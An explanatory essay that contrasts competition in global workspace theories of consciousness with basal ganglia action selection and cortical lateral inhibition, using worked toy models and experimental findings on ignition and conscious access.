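# Basal ganglia action selection and cortical lateral inhibition as competition without conscious access

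## Conscious access, the global workspace and what a selection circuit does

Brains contain many selection circuits, which let one or a few competing signals take effect and hold back the rest. The basal ganglia, a group of nuclei beneath the cortex, help select which movement an animal makes. In visual cortex, neurons suppress other neurons at the same stage of processing (lateral inhibition), so a strong response to one part of a scene weakens responses to the surrounding parts. Neuroscientists do not usually identify either kind of circuit with consciousness.

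Competition is nevertheless central to global workspace theory, one of the best-known scientific theories of consciousness, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in *A cognitive theory of consciousness* (1988). According to the theory, the brain has a store that holds very little at a time, many contents compete to enter it, and the content that gets in is the conscious one. But if competition for a limited resource marks the conscious content, then the basal ganglia look like a conscious workspace too, since an animal's possible movements compete for one set of limbs. A patch of visual cortex also looks like one. Either competition for the workspace differs from competition in these other places, or the mark of consciousness is something that accompanies competition. The same problem arises for artificial neural networks, because researchers have found circuits inside language models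 that promote one option and suppress others.

### Access and experience

"Conscious" has at least two meanings, and the puzzle mainly concerns conscious access, the state in which a content is available for report, reasoning and the flexible control of action. A driver who sees a red light has conscious access to its colour if they can say that it is red, infer that the cross traffic has green and choose to brake. Another meaning is phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, or what it is like for the driver to see red. Whether the two are the same thing is disputed.

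Ned Block (1995) distinguished conscious access from phenomenal consciousness in *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness*. He defined a person as having conscious access to a content when a representation of it is "poised" for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Meeting all three conditions is enough, but Block did not require the one about speech, because he wanted to allow that chimpanzees have access to some of what they perceive. Stoljar points out in *In Praise of Poise* that "poised" describes a disposition, so the content has to be ready for use, but the person may never use it.

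Access in this sense is a relation between parts of a system. Block compares it to his car, which is accessible to him now but will not be once his wife has taken it, even though the car itself will be the same. Likewise, a representation gains or loses access depending on what the systems that control reasoning and action can do with it. If that is right, one would have to trace where a circuit's output goes to find conscious access, because examining the circuit alone could not reveal it, however strong the competition inside.

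Conscious access also requires more than some influence on behaviour. Block's example is blindsight, a condition in which damage to visual cortex leaves a person with a blind region in the visual field. When an experimenter shows a vertical line in that region, the patient reports seeing nothing but guesses correctly when pressed to choose between vertical and horizontal. One explanation is that a specialised visual process still affects the response directly but no longer reaches the systems that reason and plan. Block chose his definition so that such guesses would not count as access, and he acknowledged that this was a choice, since access comes in degrees and kinds. By this definition, a circuit that selects a movement and sends the command to the muscles does not make anything consciously accessible merely by affecting behaviour.

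### The parts of global workspace theory

Baars imagines a hall full of experts, each speaking a technical jargon that the others only half understand. They face a problem that none of them can solve alone. A blackboard at the front has room for one message. Nobody chairs the meeting, so the experts compete or band together to get a message onto the board, where everyone in the hall can then read it and respond.

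The experts stand for specialised processes, such as those that analyse syntax, recognise faces or control a practised movement. These processes are fast and unconscious, they work in parallel, and each does only a narrow range of tasks well. The blackboard stands for the global workspace, a limited-capacity store whose current content becomes available to many specialised processes at once.

Baars relied on a large experimental literature as evidence of limited capacity. Listeners who repeat aloud a stream of speech played to one ear notice little more than a vague voice in the other. People can hold about seven unrelated items in immediate memory if they rehearse them, and three or four if they do not. Two demanding tasks interfere with each other when someone does them together, and Baars distinguished two kinds of interference. Similar tasks interfere because they need the same specialised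 equipment, as when both require speech. Very different tasks interfere only while they are conscious or under voluntary control, and the interference fades as they become automatic with enough practice. The theory has therefore included competition for both local resources and a central resource from the start, and only competition for the central resource has a special tie to consciousness. Even that tie is loose, because Baars took interference between unlike tasks as evidence of a central capacity that underlies consciousness but allowed that some events use up that capacity without anyone reporting them as conscious.

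Messages enter the global workspace by something like a vote. Specialised processes can raise or lower each candidate message's activation, and a message drops out when its activation falls too far or a rival gains more. Baars illustrates this with the children's rhyme "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream", in which "I scream" and "ice cream" sound the same. The process for syntax favours "I scream" at the start of the line, where a subject and verb are likely, and "ice cream" after "for", where a noun is likely. However, Baars suggests that high activation may be necessary but not sufficient for conscious experience.

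The vote is followed by broadcast, which makes one content available to many consumer processes. Baars arrived at this idea partly through a problem with older theories, which treated attention as a filter that spares the brain from analysing everything. Experiments had shown that the brain analyses much of the ignored material anyway. For example, if a listener attends to a sentence about standing near the bank while the word "river" arrives at the other ear, the listener tends to take "bank" as a river bank. A filter that lets meaning through saves little work. Baars concluded that selection controls distribution, with the brain analysing a great deal and sending only a little of it everywhere. Sending it everywhere is useful because nobody can say in advance which specialised process might contribute to a new problem.

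A later version ties the limit on capacity to the broadcast. *Global workspace dynamics* (2013), by Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, proposes that a conscious content arises wherever in the cortex and thalamus several streams of input settle into a winner-take-all state, in which one candidate stays active and the others fall silent. The winner may then set off a broadcast lasting roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds. Because broadcasts on that scale interfere with each other, only one can run at a time, and a conscious moment holds between one and four unrelated items. Baars and his colleagues suggest that this small capacity may be a biological trade-off for global access. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed another version, the global neuronal workspace, which adds ignition, a sudden and self-sustaining spread of activity that marks a content's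 entry into the workspace.

Competition is easy to overrate. When Baars reissued the book in 2011, he complained that many discussions dealt with only a fifth of the theory, which proposes perhaps five necessary conditions for a conscious event. According to his glossary, a conscious content is globally distributed, internally consistent and informative, and it may also need to interact with a self-system and to have a perceptual or near-perceptual form. Competition helps to explain why contents are consistent, since two readings of an ambiguous drawing cannot both stay in the global workspace, but Baars did not list it as a separate condition.

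### Competition between two units

How little competition requires is clear from a model with two units, each of which receives an input and inhibits the other. Write I1 and I2 for the inputs, x1 and x2 for the activities, and b for the strength of the inhibition:

x1 = max(0, I1 − b·x2)

x2 = max(0, I2 − b·x1)

Each unit's activity is its input minus b times the other unit's activity. The "max" keeps activity from going below zero, because a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative. Suppose the inputs are 1.0 and 0.8, and both activities move at the same rate towards the values on the right-hand side until they stop changing.

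| Inhibition b | Final x1 | Final x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.5, unit 1 wins | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.5, unit 2 wins | 0 | 0.8 |

At b = 0.5 both units stay active, so the competition has no single winner. Their activities are 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Both are lower than they would be without inhibition, but the gap between them has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. While both units stay active, the gap is (I1 − I2)/(1 − b), so stronger inhibition widens it more.

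Once b reaches 0.8, the weaker unit's activity falls to zero, because unit 1 at its full activity of 1.0 subtracts at least 0.8 from unit 2's input of 0.8. Until b passes 1.25, the unit with the stronger input wins wherever the activities start. Above 1.25, the winner also depends on the starting state. At b = 1.5, for example, unit 2 at its full activity subtracts 1.2 from unit 1's input of 1.0, so it can hold unit 1 at zero. Unit 1 wins if both start at zero, but unit 2 wins if it starts above 0.4 and unit 1 starts at zero.

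The winning unit also stays on. Unit 1 would remain inactive until its input rose above 1.2, and then the two units would abruptly swap places. Two lines of arithmetic therefore produce a single winner that silences its rival, stays on against a somewhat stronger challenger and then gives way all at once. Descriptions of the conscious workspace often emphasize very similar properties.

But the model is simple enough to run on a pocket calculator, and nothing in it is conscious on any usual account. It also lacks access. The winning content is not available to any process of reasoning, planning or speech, because no such process receives x1 or x2.

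### How a contrast case works

A contrast case is a system that has some feature of workspace competition but, by general agreement, lacks conscious access. Such a case shows that the feature is not sufficient for conscious access, because if it were, every system with the feature would have access. The two-unit model is a contrast case with both winner-take-all competition and persistence, so neither competition alone nor the two together is sufficient.

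The argument leaves open whether competition is necessary for conscious access, and whether it is sufficient in combination with something else. A similar objection can fairly be made to broadcast alone. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* observes that global workspace theory defines the workspace by its function, and that the bloodstream would then seem to qualify, since it pools hormones and other signals and carries them to cells all over the body. But hormones can circulate without driving each other out of the blood, so the bloodstream lacks competition for a narrow entrance. The two-unit model has that competition but does not distribute signals widely. A defender of the workspace can accept both cases and say that access requires competition and broadcast together, with the right sort of consumers receiving the signals.

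In discussing animals, *The search for invertebrate consciousness* points out that a healthy human brain with its broadcast network intact plausibly suffices for conscious experience, but that global workspace theory does not specify how far this condition can be weakened before it stops sufficing. Contrast cases help locate that limit by identifying weaker conditions that do not suffice.

All of this depends on the label "without conscious access" being right. The label is safe for two equations, though some people would not rule out experience in a physical device built from them. Under integrated information theory, a rival account, anything with interacting parts could be conscious, and *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* includes a thermostat and a single photodiode among its examples. Critics count this against the theory. Doerig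 and colleagues, whose criteria *Consciousness: Matter or EMF?* summarises, hold that any theory of consciousness must deal with the apparent implication that networks of fewer than ten neurons are conscious. However, this dispute is about experience, and a thermostat that felt something would still have no access to it in Block's sense.

Circuits in a living brain are harder to label, because they belong to a person who has conscious access to many things. Researchers have to rely on what the person can do and say. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* (Esser, Lustig and Haider, 2021) describes how this is done in studies of sequence learning. Volunteers respond to stimuli that follow a hidden sequence. They get faster, then slow down when the sequence changes, which shows that they have learned something, but many cannot report it. One test asks them to produce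 a new sequence and avoid the old one. If they keep producing the old one, they lack flexible control over what they know. Another test has them bet on their answers, and low bets on correct answers suggest that they are unaware of their knowledge. The tests measure different things, and psychologists still argue over whether such knowledge is unconscious.

A missing report is even weaker evidence about experience. Block's *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007) discusses a patient, G.K., whose brain injury left him able to identify an object on either side when it appeared alone. When objects appeared on both sides, he could identify only the one on the right and denied seeing the other. Yet when he denied seeing a face on the left, a region of his brain that responds strongly to faces was almost as active as when he reported one. The face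 had lost a competition, so G.K. had no conscious access to it. He may have experienced it without knowing that he did, or the activity in that region may not have been enough for experience. As Block points out, G.K. would deny seeing the face in either case.

Conclusions about experience then depend on which theory one already accepts. Dehaene, quoted in Kemmerer's *Are we ever aware of concepts?* (2015), identifies the global availability of information with what people experience as a conscious state, so for him a system without access has no experience either. Block thinks that experience can extend beyond access. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* reports Overgaard's reply that the existing data do not demonstrate this. The field is not close to agreement, and *Consciousness science* (2025), by Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, cites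 a review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. It is safer to use a contrast case only as evidence against the claim that competition is sufficient for access, because reports and flexible behaviour provide some evidence of whether access has occurred.

Even for the basal ganglia, the label "without conscious access" needs evidence that does not depend on the theory being tested. If we apply the label because the contents of the basal ganglia never reach the global workspace, we have already assumed that access requires the workspace, so we cannot then use the basal ganglia as evidence for that claim. The evidence has to come from cases where a person's circuits demonstrably selected something that the person could not report or use flexibly.

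## Competition in the global neuronal workspace

The global neuronal workspace is the easiest version of global workspace theory to compare with other selection circuits, because Dehaene and his colleagues specified it as a network of neurons and simulated parts of it. In their models, rival contents suppress each other through ordinary inhibitory neurons. Anything that sets this competition apart must come from the rest of the network, mainly its long-range excitatory connections.

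### From local processing to broadcast

*A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) divides the brain into specialised processors, whose connections are mostly short, and a workspace of neurons whose long axons excite similar neurons in distant parts of the cortex. The workspace neurons are not confined to one area, but Dehaene and colleagues expected them to be most common in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, where the cell layers that send long-range connections are especially well developed.

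When a digit appears briefly on a screen, each visual area analyses it and passes the results to the next. Several stimuli can go through this local processing at the same time.

When the signal reaches higher areas, workspace neurons there excite the visual areas that sent it, which then send a stronger signal back up. This top-down amplification creates a loop, which builds up or fades depending on how strong the original signal was and how long it lasted.

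Meanwhile, the workspace neurons that respond to the digit excite nearby inhibitory neurons, which suppress workspace neurons that represent anything else. If a word appears a moment later, visual areas can still analyse it, but it cannot recruit enough workspace neurons to form its own loop.

If activity in the loop for the digit builds up enough, it suddenly spreads through the workspace and sustains itself, a process called ignition. The long axons then broadcast the digit to processors for perception, movement, long-term memory, evaluation and attention, so the person can name it, remember it or add it to another number.

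### Competition built from ordinary inhibition

Dehaene and colleagues tested the 1998 model on the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as "red" in green ink. Naming the ink colour takes more effort than reading the word. The simulated network had four input units for words, four for ink colours and four units for the possible spoken responses. Both sets of input units connected directly to the response units, but the connections from the word units were stronger because people read words more often than they name colours.

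When the task was to read the word, the two inputs favoured different responses. The response to the word rose faster, and lateral inhibition quickly suppressed the other one. The first simulation of the global neuronal workspace therefore already included a conflict that lateral inhibition resolved without the workspace units.

The network then had to name the ink color. It kept responding to the words, and its errors triggered a signal that made the workspace units more active. For about 30 trials, different combinations of workspace units switched on, and those that led to wrong answers tended not to recur. The network then settled on a combination that amplified the ink units and suppressed the word units. In the model's equations, a descending signal multiplies the input that a unit receives from below by a factor between 0 and 2, and the factor is 1 when there is no descending signal.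 The workspace can therefore reduce a processor's input to zero or double it, which changes how likely each response is to win.

With further practice, the connections from ink colours to responses grew stronger and the workspace units became inactive, even though the word still conflicted with the ink colour. When the network had to wait before responding, it needed workspace activity to keep the colour active during the delay, even if there was no conflicting word. In this model, then, conflict and workspace activity can each occur without the other.

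The 1998 simulation mostly concerns how the workspace helps one processor against another. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux published a model in 2003 in which two stimuli compete for the workspace itself. It appears in full in Sergent's doctoral thesis, *Dynamique de l'accès à la conscience* (2005). The model simulates the attentional blink, in which people looking for two targets in a rapid stream of images often fail to report the second if it comes about 100 to 500 milliseconds after the first.

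The network had four areas in a hierarchy. Each area had one column of neurons for each target, and each column had 80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons, for a total of 960. The columns for the two targets inhibited each other only in the upper two areas, because the attentional blink occurs even when one target is a sound and the other an image. They did so through ordinary lateral inhibition. The inhibitory neurons had only short connections within their own area, and their connections to the rival column were five times as strong as those within their own column.

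Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux gave the neurons for the first target a 40-millisecond pulse. Activity climbed through the four areas, and about 80 milliseconds later signals from the top set off sustained firing in the first target's neurons and suppressed the second target's neurons in the upper areas. When the second target arrived 150 milliseconds after the first, it activated only the lower two areas. If it arrived after 250 milliseconds, the first target's activity had decayed and the second could take over all four.

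They then tested which connections the blink depended on. With the targets 100 milliseconds apart, they removed the top-down connections, halved their strength or kept only those between neighbouring areas. Each time, the second target's activity reached the upper areas and the blink disappeared. The two targets' columns could still inhibit each other there, but this inhibition alone did not block the second target, presumably because the first target's neurons no longer fired long enough to sustain it.

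A stimulus can also compete with activity that arises within the network itself. *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2005) describes a later simulation in which a network with enough spontaneous activity could ignite by itself into one of many possible states and block signals from the senses while that state lasted. Dehaene and Changeux proposed this as a model of inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in one thing fail to notice another in plain view.

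### Ignition in a single unit

One equation is enough to show why a loop of this kind has a threshold. Let x be the activity of a unit that excites itself, a the strength of the self-excitation and I the input from outside:

x' = −x + clip(a·x + I − 0.5)

Here x' is the rate at which x changes, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The term −x makes activity decay, and 0.5 is the threshold that total excitation must exceed before the unit responds. Suppose x starts at zero and the input stays on until x settles.

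| Self-excitation a | Input I | x while the input is on | x after the input ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a = 2, an input of 0.4 is below the hurdle and produces no lasting activity. An input of 0.6 exceeds the hurdle by 0.1, so x begins to rise. Each increase in x adds twice as much excitation, which drives x up to 1. When the input ends, self-excitation minus the hurdle is 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which clip reduces to 1. This balances the leak, so x stays at 1. With a = 0.5, self-excitation is too weak to sustain activity. An input of 0.8 raises x to 0.6, the solution of x = 0.5x + 0.3, and x falls back to 0 when the input ends.

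Whether the unit ignites also depends on how long the input lasts. Once the input ends, a unit with a = 2 climbs to 1 if x is above 0.5 and falls to 0 if x is below it. An input of 0.6 must last about 1.8 time constants to get x past 0.5, and an input of 1.0 must last about 0.8 (one time constant is the time an unexcited unit takes to lose about 63% of its activity). A stimulus that ends too soon can therefore raise x without igniting the unit. If x is close to 0.5 when the input ends, a little random noise determines the outcome, so the same stimulus should sometimes ignite the unit and sometimes fail to, with few cases in between.

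Two units that only inhibit each other, like those in the earlier example, can also switch abruptly, but both become inactive once their inputs stop. Self-excitation lets the winning unit stay active after its stimulus ends.

Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, found the same arrangement in a more realistic model of one cortical area, with one excitatory and one inhibitory population of neurons. The model has a stable resting state near zero, a stable active state near 0.5 and an unstable point near 0.2. A stimulus temporarily abolishes the resting state, so activity starts to rise. When the stimulus ends, activity continues rising to the active state if it has passed the unstable point and otherwise falls back to the resting state.

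### Evidence for ignition

If the theory is right, early visual responses should be much the same whether or not a person sees a stimulus, and a late, widespread response should appear only when they do. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) tested this prediction in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* by recording electrical activity from the scalps of twelve people. A digit appeared for 16 milliseconds, and a mask of letters followed 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit's onset. The participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5, then rated its visibility on a continuous scale.

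The ratings fell into two groups, one at zero visibility and the other near the maximum. The share of digits that people saw rose steeply as the interval increased from 33 to 66 milliseconds, with an average threshold of 44 milliseconds. Two of the early brain responses barely changed with the interval, and others grew steadily. Only the P3, a broad positive wave that peaked at about 370 milliseconds, followed the same S-shaped curve as the reports. At 50 milliseconds, people saw the digit on some trials and missed it on others, even though the display was the same, and again only the P3 differed significantly between seen and unseen digits. The difference began about 270 milliseconds after the digit, and the researchers traced the late activity to a network across the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes.

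The digit and the mask were competing well before this. As the interval between them grew, an early response to the digit became larger and the corresponding response to the mask became smaller. A somewhat later response to the digit stopped about 180 milliseconds after the mask appeared, as if the mask had cut it off. Del Cul and his colleagues located both effects mainly in visual, temporal and parietal areas. Neither response to the digit differed significantly between seen and unseen digits at the 50-millisecond interval. The local competition therefore affected the chances of seeing the digit but did not appear to determine whether it was seen. However, that comparison included only nine people, so the recordings could have missed a small difference.

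Ignition also looks less clear-cut because unseen digits at 50 milliseconds still produced a small late response resembling the P3. Del Cul and colleagues interpret this response as activity that reached the higher areas but was too weak to sustain itself. This interpretation fits the theory, but the result means that some late frontal activity is not enough to show that a person saw something.

Scalp recordings locate activity only roughly. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) recorded from 176 sites using electrodes that surgeons had implanted in ten patients with epilepsy. The patients saw words for 29 milliseconds and judged whether each was emotionally positive or negative. They performed at chance when a mask followed the word, but did well and could report the words when there was no mask.

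Masked words produced a significant response at 43 of the sites, and visible words at 121. The gap was widest in the frontal lobe, where 6 of 19 sites responded to masked words and 18 of 19 to visible ones. Responses to masked words lasted 60 milliseconds on average, compared with 378 for visible words. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, visible words also made distant sites oscillate in step at 13 to 30 cycles per second, and activity at one site became a better predictor of later activity at another. Masked words had neither effect in that period.

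The direction of these influences was less clear. For visible words, the late influence ran slightly more from the back of the brain to the front than the other way. For masked words, influence from the front to the back was briefly stronger between 200 and 300 milliseconds, which Gaillard and his colleagues had not expected. They suggest that it may reflect a failed attempt to identify the word. If so, top-down signals can occur without access, and under the theory access must require the whole loop to build up.

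The comparison has other weaknesses, which Gaillard and colleagues acknowledge. A mask degrades the visual signal, so some of the difference may arise before access. Patients could carry out the task only on words they saw, so some may arise after access. Doctors placed the electrodes according to clinical need, and large parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex had none.

The most distinctive prediction is that identical stimuli should produce two separate groups of outcomes. In an attentional-blink experiment, also in Sergent's thesis, ten students rated the visibility of a number word that was the second target in a rapid stream. When the word came about 260 milliseconds after the first target, they rated it fully visible on about half of the trials and completely invisible on the other half, and almost never chose a value in between.

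Participants could use the middle of the visibility scale when it matched what they saw. In a control experiment, number words appeared alone for between 14 and 86 milliseconds before a mask. Ratings formed a single cluster at each duration and rose gradually as duration increased. Participants described seeing a few features, then some letters and finally the whole word. When Sergent and Dehaene combined the two procedures, showing the second word for 57 milliseconds soon after the first target, 15% of ratings were at zero and another cluster lay around 65% visibility. Entry to the workspace may therefore be all or none while the amount of detail that enters varies. This makes the theory harder to test with ratings alone, because a gradual rise in visibility does not count against it.

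Brain recordings offer a more direct test. In 2021, Sergent and colleagues studied people listening for sounds that were hard to detect. As Klatzmann and colleagues describe the results, early activity formed a single group across trials and grew with the strength of the sound. After about 250 milliseconds, the trials split into two groups, with activity rising to a high level in one and returning to a low level in the other. When the listeners did not have to report anything, the split still appeared in frontal and parietal areas, but activity in areas that prepare movements disappeared.

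According to *Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting*, the strong late prefrontal activity that accompanies reported stimuli in monkeys might reflect decision-making instead of conscious experience. The results without reports partly answer this common objection, because they make it unlikely that preparing a response explains all of the late activity. They do not rule out that people silently decide whether a sound occurred, which they can do without being asked.

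### The Cogitate test

Most of this evidence comes from researchers who helped to develop the theory. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group set up to test rival theories, published a comparison of global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories agreed on the design and predictions, which the consortium registered before analysing the results.

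The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols. Each image was clearly visible and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The consortium measured brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetoencephalography (which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head) and electrodes implanted in patients.

Showing images for different durations separated the response to an image's appearance from the response to its disappearance. On the workspace account, prefrontal cortex should ignite when an image appears, because new content enters the workspace, and can then go quiet. It should ignite again when the image disappears, because what the person sees has changed and the workspace should update.

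The second ignition was generally missing. Prefrontal cortex also carried little information about some features that participants presumably saw, such as which way a face was turned. Other results favoured the workspace. Activity in the lower part of the frontal lobe carried information about the category of an image, and synchrony between frontal and early visual areas depended on what was on the screen. The results also challenged integrated information theory, because the back of the cortex did not show the sustained synchrony it predicts.

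Workspace theorists can reply that ignition marks access to a content, and that people don't necessarily have access to the moment when an image disappears. The participants were looking for particular targets and had no need to notice how long each image lasted. Once they had recognised a face, their attention may have shifted well before it disappeared. The experiment also had no unseen images, so it did not repeat the comparison between seen and unseen images that provides the main evidence for ignition. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), still count ignition among the well-established signatures of conscious access, and say it happens when a stimulus crosses the threshold of awareness.

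This reply is reasonable, but the theory's supporters had accepted the prediction in advance. If its failure means only that people were not attending, the prediction could never have counted against the theory. In a better test, experimenters would ask people to notice the disappearance on some trials and would look for ignition on those trials. For now, the evidence supports a late, widespread change when a hard-to-see stimulus becomes reportable, but it is much weaker for the claim that every change in what a person sees requires one.

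### What the workspace adds to inhibition

Even in models built by supporters of the workspace theory, inhibition in the workspace is the same kind that settles a conflict between two colour names. Ignition looks like a better candidate for what makes the workspace special, but it also occurs in the single unit with a = 2 and in the one-area model of Klatzmann and colleagues. Any patch of tissue that excites itself strongly enough could ignite, whether or not the rest of the brain could use the result.

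The theory therefore depends on how far the loop extends. Klatzmann and colleagues also modelled 40 areas of the macaque cortex, using measured connections between them. Depending on the settings, a brief visual stimulus led to sustained activity in no areas, in all areas, or only in association areas, which combine information from several sources. Only the last pattern matched recordings from real brains. The researchers had adjusted the model to produce two stable states in one prefrontal area, and the connections then produced two stable states in about 17 areas. Visual cortex responded briefly, and about equally whether or not a trial ended in ignition.

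The other addition is the broadcast, which is mostly assumed rather than simulated. In the 2003 model, a target counts as reportable if its neurons fire strongly in the upper areas. The model has no circuits for speech, memory or planning to receive the signal, and Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux hypothesized that such firing would spread through a whole brain. Their 960-neuron network therefore lacks conscious access, as the two-unit model does, although it has competition, top-down amplification and ignition.

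In this theory, a contest in the brain leads to conscious access only if the winner joins a loop across distant areas and reaches many different processors. In 1998, Dehaene and his colleagues listed the basal ganglia among the motor circuits that connect to the workspace, so a contest between movements there would be local.

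## How the basal ganglia select actions

An animal has many circuits that can start a movement, and they all share one body. In a rat, separate circuits control feeding, grooming, fleeing and turning towards a touch, and several may be active at once. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, called choosing between them the selection problem and argued that the basal ganglia evolved to solve it. This is now a standard view. Scholarpedia's *Models of basal ganglia* lists action selection and reinforcement learning as the two essential functions of these nuclei. But some researchers think the cortex makes the choice and the basal ganglia only determine when or how vigorously the animal acts on it. If they are right, the basal ganglia may be a poor example of competition without conscious access.

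### The case for a central selector

Redgrave and colleagues imagine an animal that can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time. Each behaviour has a salience, a single measure of urgency that combines external factors, such as the sight of food, with internal ones, such as hunger. A good selection mechanism should select the most salient behaviour. It should do so quickly even when the lead is small, and the losing behaviours should not distort the selected one's movements. The mechanism also needs some persistence. Otherwise an animal that was both hungry and thirsty would eat until hunger fell just below thirst, drink until thirst fell just below hunger, and keep switching.

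Mutual inhibition, as in the two-unit model described earlier, could meet all of these requirements, but it needs many connections. If each of n competitors inhibits every other, the network has n(n − 1) connections. If each competitor sends one connection to a central selector and receives one back, the network has 2n. Ten competitors therefore need 90 connections with mutual inhibition and 20 with a central selector, and a hundred need 9,900 and 200. The circuits that start movements lie far apart, some in the cortex and some in the brainstem, so most connections between them would be long and use a lot of resources.

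A separate selector also makes it easier to change one part of the system without disturbing the rest. If selection instead emerged from connections between the systems for feeding, drinking and escape, a change that improved feeding might also alter how often the animal stopped to drink.

The wiring argument is only about long connections. A central selector still has to compare its inputs, and Redgrave and colleagues suggested that it does this through short-range mutual inhibition inside the basal ganglia, although they acknowledged that nobody had yet identified the connections responsible. They also expected other kinds of selection to occur throughout the brain. They claimed that the basal ganglia settle conflicts between widely separated systems, perhaps including systems that compete for attention or memory.

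### Disinhibition

The basal ganglia have two input nuclei: the striatum, which is the largest of the group, and the subthalamic nucleus. Both receive excitatory signals from nearly the whole cortex and from parts of the thalamus and the limbic system. Many fibres to the striatum branch off larger fibres that continue to motor areas, so the striatum may receive a copy of a command already on its way to the muscles.

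The two output nuclei of the basal ganglia are the internal segment of the globus pallidus and a part of the substantia nigra. Neurons there fire constantly, even when the animal is still, and inhibit their targets. Some of these targets are in the thalamus, which sends signals back to the cortex, and others are in motor areas of the midbrain and brainstem. When the output neurons blocking an action stop firing, their targets are released from inhibition and the action can go ahead. This release is called disinhibition.

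Suppose something brushes a rat's whiskers. The touch excites neurons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that connects directly to the circuits that turn the head. The substantia nigra is inhibiting the colliculus, so at first the head does not move. But the colliculus also sends signals through the thalamus to the striatum. Striatal neurons, which are nearly silent at rest, start to fire and inhibit the nigral neurons that were inhibiting the colliculus. The colliculus can then turn the head. The route from the striatum straight to the basal ganglia's output nuclei, which include the nigra, is called the direct pathway.

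The subthalamic nucleus excites the output nuclei over a wide area, which strengthens the inhibition of many actions at once. This effect arrives before the more focused signal from the striatum. Redgrave and colleagues suggested that this brief inhibition interrupts whatever the animal is doing and helps a new action take over.

In the indirect pathway, a second population of striatal neurons inhibits the external segment of the pallidum, which normally inhibits both the subthalamic nucleus and the output nuclei. Activity in these striatal neurons therefore tends to increase basal ganglia output and suppress movement. Dopamine makes neurons of the direct pathway more responsive and those of the indirect pathway less so. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and patients have difficulty starting movements. The classical explanation is that the indirect pathway has become too active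 and the direct pathway not active enough.

The output signal need not contain instructions for the movement itself. When experimenters silenced a rat's substantia nigra with a drug, the animal could still locate an object moving among its whiskers and bite it accurately. But it could not resist biting, and unlike a normal rat, it did not get used to repeated touches. In this case the nigra controlled whether the movement command got through, while other circuits supplied the aim and coordination.

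### A simplified selection circuit

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave turned this anatomy into a network in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001). The network has a separate channel for each action. Striatal neurons inhibit the output neurons of their own channel only, while subthalamic neurons excite the output neurons of every channel. A simplified version needs only one equation:

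output_i = max(0, 0.2 + 0.3 × (sum of all saliences) − 0.9 × salience_i)

The 0.2 is the constant firing of the output neurons at rest. The second term is the shared excitation from the subthalamic nucleus, and the third is the focused inhibition from the striatum. If three actions have saliences of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the saliences sum to 1.5, so every channel starts from 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65.

| Action | Salience | Striatal inhibition | Output |
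|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Because the output is inhibitory, only the first action can go ahead. The second would go ahead if it were the only active one, since its output would be 0.2 + 0.15 − 0.45, which is below zero. It stays blocked here because the other two actions increase the shared excitation.

Unlike the two-unit model, this circuit settles a competition without mutual inhibition between the competitors and has no memory. The same saliences always produce the same outputs, regardless of which action was under way before. In a later version of the network, a loop outside the basal ganglia makes the winning action persist. Once the output nuclei release part of the thalamus from inhibition, that part excites the cortical neurons that support the action.

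The equation works less well when there are many strong competitors, because the shared excitation keeps growing. With saliences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, the sum is 1.9 and the strongest action still has an output of 0.05, so no action is fully released from inhibition. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (1998), in *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device*, used the same saliences in a simulation with more of the real circuitry. The action with salience 0.6 became active first and was selected. The action with salience 0.5 came next and stayed blocked. When the action with salience 0.8 became active, it was selected and the network suppressed the other two. They then removed the external pallidum's inhibition of the subthalamic nucleus. The network no longer released the winning actions properly, and the inhibition of the first action rose as soon as the second became active. They suggested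 that this connection keeps selection working when the number of competitors or their relative strength changes. On this account, part of the classical indirect pathway helps to regulate selection instead of simply stopping movement.

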